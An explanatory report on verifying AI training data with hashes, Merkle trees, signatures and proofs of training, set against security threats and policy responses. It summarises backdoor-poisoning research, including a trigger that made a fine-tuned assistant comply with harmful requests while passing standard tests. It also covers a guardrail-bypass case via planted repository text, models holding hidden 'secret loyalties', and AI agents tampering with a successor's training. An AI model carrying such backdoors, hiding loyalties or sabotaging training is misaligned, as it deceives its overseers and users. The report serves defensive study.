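# Cryptographic Verification of AI Training Data for National Security

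## What a training data record is and the cryptography it uses

Cryptographic verification of AI training data means using hashes, digital signatures and related techniques to check what data an AI model was trained on. A developer trains a model and makes a claim about its data. A verifier, who may be a customer, a regulator or a foreign government, wants stronger evidence for the claim than the developer's word. Both rely on a record of the data's provenance, which covers where the data came from, who changed it and how, and which model the developer trained on it.

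Security agencies care about such records because an attacker can compromise a model through its training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, says that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

### How a model learns

A large language model predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. The developer first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program then takes a batch of tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each one from those before it, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This is one training step, and the program repeats it with the next batch.

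Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the scale, since its developers published their data and code along with the weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a smaller version with 7 billion weights that learned from 5.93 trillion tokens, drawn from 3.87 billion documents, in batches of about 4 million tokens. That makes roughly 1.4 million steps. (The last step in the list of saved copies in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) is number 1,413,814.)

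This long first stage is pre-training. The Olmo team followed it with mid-training, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and worked answers, and then a stage on long documents. Post-training comes last and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It uses far less data, about 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training program rewards the good ones, so some of the training data does not exist until training is under way. A model's training history can also branch. The team ran mid-training twice in parallel for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, and merged the two resulting sets of weights.

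Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the weights partway through training, so that they can resume after a crash. The number they release varies widely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that released checkpoints are roughly 4 billion tokens apart for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 210 billion apart for Apertus 8B, another open model.

### Why the weights do not reveal the data

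Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 gigabytes. The tokens used to pre-train them, at four bytes each, take up about 23.7 terabytes, roughly 1,700 times as much. Training blends the effects of every batch into the same weights. Models memorise some passages, and a tester can sometimes extract them, but nobody can recover a list of sources from the finished weights.

Working forwards from the data to the weights is easier, at least in principle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that the weights are the nearly deterministic result of the sequence of data, the settings and the random seed, so a verifier who had all of these could repeat the training and compare the weights. In practice, the repeat takes as much computation as the original, and small differences in how hardware rounds numbers mean that no two runs end in exactly the same weights.

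A developer can also invent a training history. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the crudest forgery, in which the developer claims that training started from the finished weights. The paper defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The procedure must resist anyone who tries to pass off a different dataset using any feasible amount of computing. A useful record has to begin before training does, because afterwards a true account and a careful forgery may look much the same.

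### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a US government standard, always produces 32 bytes. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so you can't tell from the hashes that the inputs differ by only one capital letter. To check a copy of a dataset, a verifier hashes it again and compares the two hashes. This check relies on it being hard to find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* that practical collision attacks had reached only 31 of SHA-256's 64 steps. A model's weights are also a small digest of a large input, but they make a poor fingerprint because recomputing them takes a whole training run and the developer chooses the starting point. The same text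 with different line endings has a different hash, so a developer who cleans the data needs one hash from before the cleaning and another from after it.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. If a news agency signs the hash of its archive with its private key, anyone with the public key can confirm that the agency signed that exact archive. Under the usual standard of security, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes it, an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one.

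A digital signature can be defeated by theft of the private key or by an advance in mathematics. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, though officials saw no immediate threat. The advisory, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that weaken some systems now in use. The details are still secret. Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, was briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything built on RSA or elliptic curves, which together underlie most signatures today. Hash functions are almost surely safe, according to Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer*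 (2026), and the companies' joint statement exempts the official US post-quantum standards. A training data record can therefore keep its hashes, but its signatures need the quantum-resistant schemes that the NSA sheet had already recommended for datasets in May 2025.

A Merkle tree extends the hash from one file to a whole collection. For four documents, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, and does the same for C and D. The developer then joins the two results and hashes them to get the Merkle root. To show that C belongs to the collection, the developer provides C, the hash of D and the hash of the A–B pair. The verifier hashes C, combines it with the hash of D and hashes the pair, then combines the result with the A–B hash, hashes again, and checks that the final value matches the root. This proof needs two hashes from the developer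 for four documents, and one more each time the collection doubles.

This is what makes records of very large datasets practical. Consider a corpus of 15 billion documents:

- Two to the power 33 is about 8.6 billion and two to the power 34 is about 17.2 billion, so the tree needs 34 levels of hashing above the documents' own hashes.
- A membership proof holds one 32-byte hash per level: 34 × 32 = 1,088 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph.
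- The documents' own hashes, the leaves of the tree, fill 15 billion × 32 bytes = 480 gigabytes. The levels above them take nearly as much again, though the developer can recompute those when needed.
- The root, the only part that the verifier must hold in advance, is 32 bytes.

The 9.97 billion documents from which the Olmo team drew its pre-training text would also need 34 levels.

A scheme's designer chooses what each leaf covers, and that choice determines what can later be checked against the root. In the scheme of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf covers a training example together with its source, its licence and a digest of how the developer processed it, so nobody can change the licence afterwards without detection. *OVIG* (2026) adds each item's position to its leaf, so the root also fixes the order of the data, which affects the final weights. Documents may also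 be the wrong unit for a leaf. The training mixes that Ettinger and colleagues released are reconstructions of what the program sampled. They list any document that contributed at least one token, so a tree over those documents would cover text that the model was never trained on.

A commitment is a published value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. It must be binding, so that the developer cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, so that nobody learns the data from it. A bare hash is binding but not reliably hiding, because anyone who suspects that it was made from a particular leaked document can hash that document and compare. The usual remedy, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses, is to mix in a secret random number before hashing. A developer might publish a commitment to a dataset in March, train in April and open the commitment to a regulator in June.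 The regulator then knows that the developer did not rewrite the dataset after seeing how the model turned out, but does not yet know whether the April run used that dataset.

An append-only log is a record that people can add to but cannot alter or delete from without detection. In the standard construction, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Suppose entry 1 records that a dataset arrived and entry 2 records that 40,000 duplicates were removed. If someone alters entry 1, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 2. Someone who controls the entire log could still rewrite every entry from that point on, so an outside auditor, public log or blockchain has to hold a recent hash. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) apply this idea to training with a program that writes a signed entry for every step, binding the batch of data to fingerprints of the weights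 before and after. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed that developers place the details of a training run in a hash tree and sign its root.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a developer could prove that a training example belongs to the Merkle tree with a published root without disclosing which example it is. The proof system must let an honest developer prove any true statement and prevent a dishonest one from proving a false one. The developer must also prove that it knows a dataset with the published root, because proving only that one exists would be nearly meaningless. There are vastly more possible datasets than 32-byte values, so practically any root has a matching dataset. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256,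 where a counting argument shows that collisions exist without finding one.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted chip. Some cameras already use a related method, in which the maker seals a private key in tamper-resistant hardware and the camera signs each photograph with it, so a viewer can check that the picture came from that device. For a training run, the processor would hash the training program and the data as they load and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier does not need to see the data or repeat the training, but has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

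### Five claims about training data

A record built with these tools can support five separate claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

| Claim | What it asserts | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is unchanged | Hashes, Merkle roots |
| Origin | The data came from the named source | Digital signatures, signing devices |
| Use | The developer trained the model on this data | Proof of training data, by replay, zero-knowledge proof or attestation |
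| Completeness | The developer trained the model on nothing else | The same methods, over the whole run from the first weights |
| Content | The data is free of harmful material | Inspection; cryptography can show at most that an inspection took place |

Suppose an air force buys a model that answers mechanics' questions, and the developer says it trained the model on 1,000 helicopter repair manuals. The developer hashed the manuals on arrival, and the hashes still match a year later, which shows that the files have kept their integrity. But the claim about their origin is false, because the files came from a copycat website that had altered some of the bolt settings.

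If the manuals have a valid signature from the helicopter's manufacturer, the signature proves where they came from, but not that the model was trained on them. The developer may have left the manuals in storage and trained the model on posts from hobbyist forums.

Even if the developer proves that the manuals went into training, it could still have trained the model on something else beforehand. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this concern, in which a developer trains first on privately scraped data and then on the declared dataset. A claim of completeness therefore has to cover the initial weights and, if the developer started from another company's model, that model's history too. It also has to show that other data was absent, which is harder to check than presence. Liu and Sharma provide separate queries for whether a sample was in the training data and whether it was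 not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check that uses much less compute than the training run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items.

In the final case, the developer trains only on the 1,000 manuals, but an employee of the manufacturer slipped a dangerous instruction into one of them before the company signed it. This is data poisoning, which means putting material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The model learns the dangerous instruction even though the hashes match, the signature is valid, and the proof of training is sound.

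## The threats that make training data a security matter

Pre-training text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore try to plant dangerous instructions in a model's training data without an insider's help or breaking into any system.

### Poisoning from outside

Researchers used to assume that, to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, that would be about 6 billion tokens, far more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

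They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

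The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this crude effect because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

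With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100, it did not work. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference to the backdoor's success. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

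The same pattern appeared in two experiments that required less compute. In one, the team resumed training a partly trained open model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them when it was not. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned assistant also did about as well as a clean one on standard ability tests, so a buyer could not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

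Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, and that earlier findings on this conflict. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also did not test whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a particular kind of task, would need more documents.

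The experiment also used less training data relative to model size than is now common. It stopped at 40 tokens per weight, while the smaller Olmo 3 model learned from about 850. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, takes the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. That may be right, but the experiment does not establish that the number is always 250.

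Even if the true number were several times higher, the poisoned documents would be very hard to find by reading through the data. If 250 of them were among the 3.87 billion documents used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model, about one document in 15.5 million would be poisoned. An inspector choosing documents at random would have to read 10.7 million for an even chance of finding a poisoned one.

Automatic filters can scan all the training data, but they have to recognise a poisoned example to catch it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer attacks on post-training data that make this harder. In the first, Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. In the second, Inductive Backdoors, the model learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from other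 examples, so neither had to appear in the training data.

A verifier facing this threat therefore wants to check the claim about the data's content, which is the claim cryptography supports least. Cryptography better supports claims about origin and use. If someone discovers that a website was planting poisoned text last spring, a developer with good records can identify which of its models were trained on text from that site.

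In a 2025 case, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly included it in the training data for its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne present this as evidence that such attacks are already happening, and stress that one person carried it out alone. But Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, and DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that the data included the text. If DeepSeek had published a Merkle root of the training data before training, it could have settled the question with a membership proof of about a kilobyte.

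### Insiders and secret loyalties

Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker who wants to poison it usually needs inside access to the company. One exception is user ratings, which some developers also train on. Banerjee and Aarne think this data probably gets less vetting than web text, because developers expect strangers to tamper with the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. An insider can also study the company's filters and learn what they miss.

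This is part of a broader argument that AI developers and governments neglect integrity. Information security traditionally has three aims: keeping secrets, preventing tampering (integrity), and keeping systems running. Companies lose money when their services go down, so the market gives them enough reason to prevent outages. For secrecy, there is at least a detailed study by the research institute RAND on how to stop the theft of model weights, with a threat model and a set of defences. Banerjee and Aarne find nothing comparable for integrity, which they use to cover the weights and training infrastructure as well as the data. The lack of such a framework is decent evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show how likely the attacks are.

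They divide the attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its mildest form is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking many questions on sensitive topics. A backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive throughout testing. The worst form is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger and hides this.

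They judged, however, that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, situational awareness and independence to carry out a secret loyalty, though models might gain these in the near future. They were unsure whether anyone could instil one through pre-training data, because an outsider has so little control over what survives the filters. They thought state sabotage unlikely for the time being, in part because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build general AI. That last premise has since become harder to defend. By November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, was describing America as racing to build superintelligence.

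Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. The two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They worry especially about executives, who can often override security controls and can easily explain unusual access. They list AI agents with their own goals as a separate threat. Developers already use models to write code, and such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor.

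A verifier worried about insiders needs all three claims of integrity, use and completeness. Suppose a review team approves 50,000 example conversations on Monday and training starts on Thursday. The hash shows whether anyone changed the set in between, proof of use shows that the training program loaded it, and proof of completeness rules out a second, unapproved set. This assumes that the insider was not on the review team and did not hold the signing key. If the insider runs the company, an outside party must also keep a copy of the record.

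An insider could also train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real model's weights with the poisoned ones, without touching the training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed hashes of each checkpoint the most promising defence, because the substituted weights would not match the last signed hash. They also want auditable data records, better security for the computers, tests of the finished model and monitoring once it is in use. They include monitoring because they accept that nobody may ever be certain a model is clean.

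### Models trained abroad on unknown data

A developer that suspects its own staff can at least inspect its training data, but a company that downloads someone else's model usually can't inspect the data used to train it.

Many American companies are in this position with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Lohn (2026) told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that American companies had lost the lead in such models. Lohn said that even major firms choose Chinese ones because they can run them on their own servers and avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. To protect their data, these firms accept models whose training history they do not know, which is close to the imbalance that Banerjee and Aarne criticize.

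The November report came from a seven-month investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees' chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American phone networks. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than radios on a tower, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

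The report also finds that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It does not allege that anyone planted a backdoor, but the finding is consistent with the poisoning experiments, in which the backdoored assistant passed its ordinary tests.

The committees also asked whether the data had been taken without permission. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said that the investigation covered where the models came from, what data and techniques went into them, and whether their developers had relied on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. The House Select Committee on China (2025) had already accused DeepSeek of training on material unlawfully obtained from American models. A buyer might therefore worry about planted data in a model, stolen data, or both.

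To address either worry, the buyer needs assurance that the record of training data is complete, from the first random weights through every later adaptation. A list of declared sources is not enough, because a developer that had harvested a competitor's outputs through fake accounts would leave them out. On its own, the buyer can only hash the downloaded file and check that it matches the one the developer published. This rules out tampering in transit but not problems introduced before the file was published.

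### Sales of training data to rival states

US officials also worry that good, uncorrupted data sold by American firms will make a rival's models better.

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published by the legal site Lawfare in September, Dagher (2026) argues that policymakers have concentrated on chips and ignored AI's other main ingredient, training data. AI companies can no longer collect all the data they need from the internet, so they buy specialised data from firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Some American data firms also sell to Chinese labs, and Dagher contends that existing law would let the government stop these sales.

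The training data that suppliers sell has changed a lot from the labelled pictures of a few years ago. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry, describes suppliers that build tasks, simulated workplaces for a model to practise in, and programs that check its answers. A recording of how a person used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a full record of a piece of office work for about 10,000. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading US lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data.

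Nobody has good figures for the sales to China. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That would average $83 million each, a small fraction of Hovde's figure for a leading lab. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the total came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who used estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that the total covers more than the most advanced products, and there is no separate estimate for the simulated environments. The figures for individual companies are more concrete. According to Roko's Basilisk, Chinese labs accounted for about 2 per cent of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and pay a smaller firm, AfterQuery, $50 million or more a year.

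Scale AI has taken the firmest public position against the trade. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, published on the company's blog on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) says that Scale does not sell data to Chinese labs or train models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell argues that training data contains the expertise of the people who made it and reveals what the labs that ordered it are working towards. Fenkell wants every supplier to the American military to adopt Scale's policy.

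Scale would gain from that. It sells to the Pentagon, the post also advertises its defence work, and the proposed standard would shut out competitors that have Chinese customers. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of Scale and of another rival, Micro1, have publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive has denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Fenkell may still be right about the value of the data, but these interests are a reason to look for support from people who do not compete with Mercor. The two House committees' report provides some, since it also finds that American firms are helping to supply the data behind Chinese models.

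It is less clear that a ban would achieve much. It would certainly cost American firms some business, since Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. But Chinese labs could buy data elsewhere. One domestic supplier was valued at $1 billion on just $30 million in orders, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, and Huxiu reports that another, UniPat, was in talks at $2.5 billion. Appen, an Australian company, also increasingly serves Chinese developers, as Palazzolo has reported. Data can also get out through breaches. Mercor lost 4 terabytes in one, according to Huxiu, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the episode as a sign that America's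 advantage in specialised data is disappearing.

A provenance record could help trace such sales but not stop them. A supplier could sign the hash of every dataset it delivers, together with the customer's name, and enter the signed record in an append-only log. If an identical copy later turned up at a lab in another country, an investigator could work out which delivery it came from. Changing a single character would break the match for the whole file, although a Merkle tree with one leaf per task would still identify the unchanged tasks.

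The log also wouldn't prove Scale's own assurance, because a list of deliveries doesn't show that there were no others. To establish that a foreign model had learned from American data, a verifier would need both the claim of origin and the claim of use, and the claim of use requires help from the foreign lab.

### Reasons firms have of their own

Commercial buyers have been cheated often enough to want better records for reasons unrelated to national security. Huxiu reports that AI labs now test the data they buy by comparing models trained with and without it, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. Some suppliers have reportedly sold synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. A signature only partly fixes this problem of false origin. If a cardiologist signs 500 answers about heart disease, the buyer knows that the cardiologist vouched for them, but a machine may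 still have written them all.

Benchmark contamination is another reason to verify training data. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and if a model was trained on those questions, its score overstates its ability. Huxiu mentions reports of people buying questions to climb the rankings. A customer who relies on the score needs completeness, because the test must be absent from all of the training data. A dated commitment makes this easier to show. If a developer commits to its entire training set in March and examiners write new questions in April, the questions can't be in the set, and the developer doesn't have to reveal any of it. The customer still needs proof that the model was trained only on that set.

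However, no record would fix a flawed test. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. According to Huxiu, 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems in a spot check had serious faults.

Licensing disputes can also require a developer to prove that data was absent from training. Epoch AI, a research group cited by Lawfare, projects that developers will exhaust the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Owners of unused archives may then be able to charge more, and will have more reason to find out who took theirs without paying. A developer that paid for a newspaper's archive can use a membership proof to show that its copy was licensed. Showing that it never trained on another newspaper's archive is much harder. Opposing lawyers can also request a precise record of the training data as evidence, so a developer with something to hide has a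 reason not to keep one.

### How much of this is ordinary data security

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) is sceptical of treating AI data as a wholly new problem. Sherman argues that many of the risks apply to data of any kind, and that organisations can reduce them with the access controls, monitoring and encryption that standards bodies already recommend. Sherman makes exceptions for data poisoning and backdoors in neural networks.

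The argument is persuasive in the case of theft. A company that wants to keep its specialised data from a rival should start by controlling who can copy it, and a proof of training adds little protection. Ordinary measures, such as requiring two people to approve a change, also address much of the insider problem.

Sherman's September 2025 brief is also persuasive about the threats that standard security controls miss. Access controls do not keep out a poisoned web page, because the developer downloads the page voluntarily, and encryption protects poisoned and clean documents alike. Sherman recommends filtering the data and testing the trained model instead. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed how few poisoned documents a filter might have to catch.

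Hashes and signatures have the same limit as encryption, but they can help show that a model was trained on the filtered dataset. A customer gains nothing from careful filtering if the developer then trains on a different copy.

Sherman also proposes that organisations adopt a "Know Your Supplier" rule and check the security practices of everyone who provides them with data or models. This may be the most practical advice available to a firm using a renamed model that passed through three other companies, but it works only if someone in the chain knows where the model came from. Sherman also warns against focusing on one kind of data at a time, as policymakers did with training data around 2017 and have since done with model weights. The brief lists seven components that need protection, including the test data, the weights and the interfaces that programs use to access a model. An attacker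 who cannot reach a well-guarded training set may target another component instead.

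## What governments and buyers ask for

A company that follows Sherman's advice to know its supplier must decide what to ask. Since May 2025, security agencies have published several sets of voluntary recommendations that call for hashes, signatures and logs. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have passed binding rules that touch on training data, but these mostly require a description of the data or good security in general.

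### Signed records and certificates

The NSA and its partners, including the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote their May 2025 sheet mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They recommend recording every change to the data in a signed, append-only provenance database. The organisation signs the original data with a quantum-resistant signature, and anyone who later revises the data signs the revision.

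The developer should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. This protects an honest developer against tampering, but it gives a customer no evidence that the developer made the check or that the training program then loaded the data in the database.

Many of these organisations buy models instead of training them. The agencies advise such buyers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate from dataset and model providers that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" greatly weakens this assurance, because a developer with 250 poisoned documents in its training data could honestly sign the certificate if it had never found them. A developer can also reduce what it has to declare by searching less. The agencies would ideally like providers to describe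 their filtering methods too and supply test results as evidence, but they concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, which they call "a best-effort endeavor".

The ledger also works poorly for web data. A crawl of the open web has no curated original, so the developer has no trusted hashes to compare with its own. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data to avoid it until there is a way to establish trust in it. A small developer that followed this advice could hardly pre-train a language model.

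In March 2026 the security agencies of eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, released joint guidance on AI supply chains. NCSC-NZ published New Zealand's copy as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The agencies suggest questions for vendors, such as how they ensure nobody has tampered with the training data. They also recommend writing security requirements into contracts, which could include a right to audit the vendor.

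The agencies caution that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and miss any change made before the source published it. Hashing would not have caught the altered bolt settings in the helicopter manuals from the copycat website, because someone had changed them before the developer hashed anything. The agencies expect better methods, now under development, to show every change since a dataset was created.

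One of their suggestions, a reproducible build, comes close to a proof of use. The developer releases a model's components with instructions for assembling them, and the user builds the model and compares its checksum with the official one. This works well for ordinary software, but building a large language model this way means repeating its training run, with the cost and rounding problems that involves.

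### Bills of materials

The eight countries' agencies also tell organisations to require an AI bill of materials. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products are affected.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a set of minimum elements for such a list. The set has 50 fields, ten of which describe datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. The provenance field covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, how they collected, processed and labelled the data, and how they generated any synthetic data. In the sensitivity field, the supplier states whether the dataset contains personal, copyrighted or national security information.

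The list also has a field for the hash of the model's weights, but no field links it to the dataset's hash. A supplier could enter the correct hash of a clean dataset and the correct hash of a model trained on something else, and both would pass a check. The working group describes the dataset hash as a single value computed over the dataset file, which does not let a buyer check one document at a time. A supplier could allow such checks by entering a Merkle root instead.

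The working group considered adding a field for a system's level of autonomy. Its members agreed that autonomy matters for security but left the field out, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. They also state that the minimum elements are not mandatory. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the document to change as the technology does.

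In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum. Friedman led earlier US government work on software bills of materials. They also find some of the list's fields too open-ended to fill in consistently, and propose a shorter list. They think suppliers could provide a dataset's name, version, location, hash or equivalent, sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator today. They want further work on the dataset's underlying sources, the datasets it derives from, its country of origin and its processing history before anyone standardises those fields.

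A buyer worried about poisoning or stolen data most needs the second group of fields, but Friedman and Leiserson expect these to stay empty for many of the most widely used models, because the developers treat training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and have suppliers mark each gap as a "known unknown". The buyer would then at least know what the supplier cannot or will not disclose.

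CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the general list for all software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). They similarly say that whoever writes an SBOM should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. But the update adds no fields for AI, and it lets suppliers leave out files that are not code, so a supplier could omit a training dataset and still follow the guidance.

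The agencies want the list to be complete enough for a customer to safely conclude that a component is absent, but their document does not cover checking whether the list is accurate and complete. The author's signature shows only that nobody has changed the list since signing. For more assurance, the agencies suggest analysing the finished program for unlisted components, which nobody can do for the training data behind a language model.

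### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The summary must follow a European Commission template and give the main types and sources of data, the amount in broad ranges, and a general account of how the developer removed illegal content. For data scraped from the web, most developers must list the top 10 per cent of domains by volume.

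This threshold makes sense for copyright, a large part of the law's purpose, because a big publisher will usually be on the list. It is much less useful against poisoning, because an attacker could host a few hundred poisoned documents on a site far too small to be listed.

Developers must also prepare a more detailed technical file, including the provenance of the data and how they selected and cleaned it, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Friedman and Leiserson point out that Annex IV of the Act requires similar documentation of training datasets and their provenance. This annex applies to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties under the Act that will bind companies once they take effect. It suggests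 that following the list could help a company comply with those duties.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers a dozen points, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any, when it was collected, and how the developer cleaned it and when they first used it.

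Neither law requires a developer to publish a hash of the data, so an outsider would have nothing to check the dataset against if the developer changed it after writing the summary. Both laws also exempt some defence systems. The AI Act does not apply to those supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's law exempts those developed for such purposes if only a federal agency can use them. A specialised model for the US Air Force could therefore fall outside both laws.

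### Defence procurement

American defence buyers have their own rules under the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. In December 2025, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must cover threats including supply chain attacks and model tampering.

Training data appears more directly in the next section of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which orders a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework must address data poisoning, and the law's definition of a covered system includes the data used to develop it. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists poisoning under the department-wide policy, but the statute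 names it only in Section 1513.)

The statute requires the Pentagon to bind contractors by amending its procurement regulations or by similar means. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the framework will also become part of CMMC, a scheme for assessing the security of defence contractors. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself and told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section requires contractors to protect training data but not to prove which data they used.

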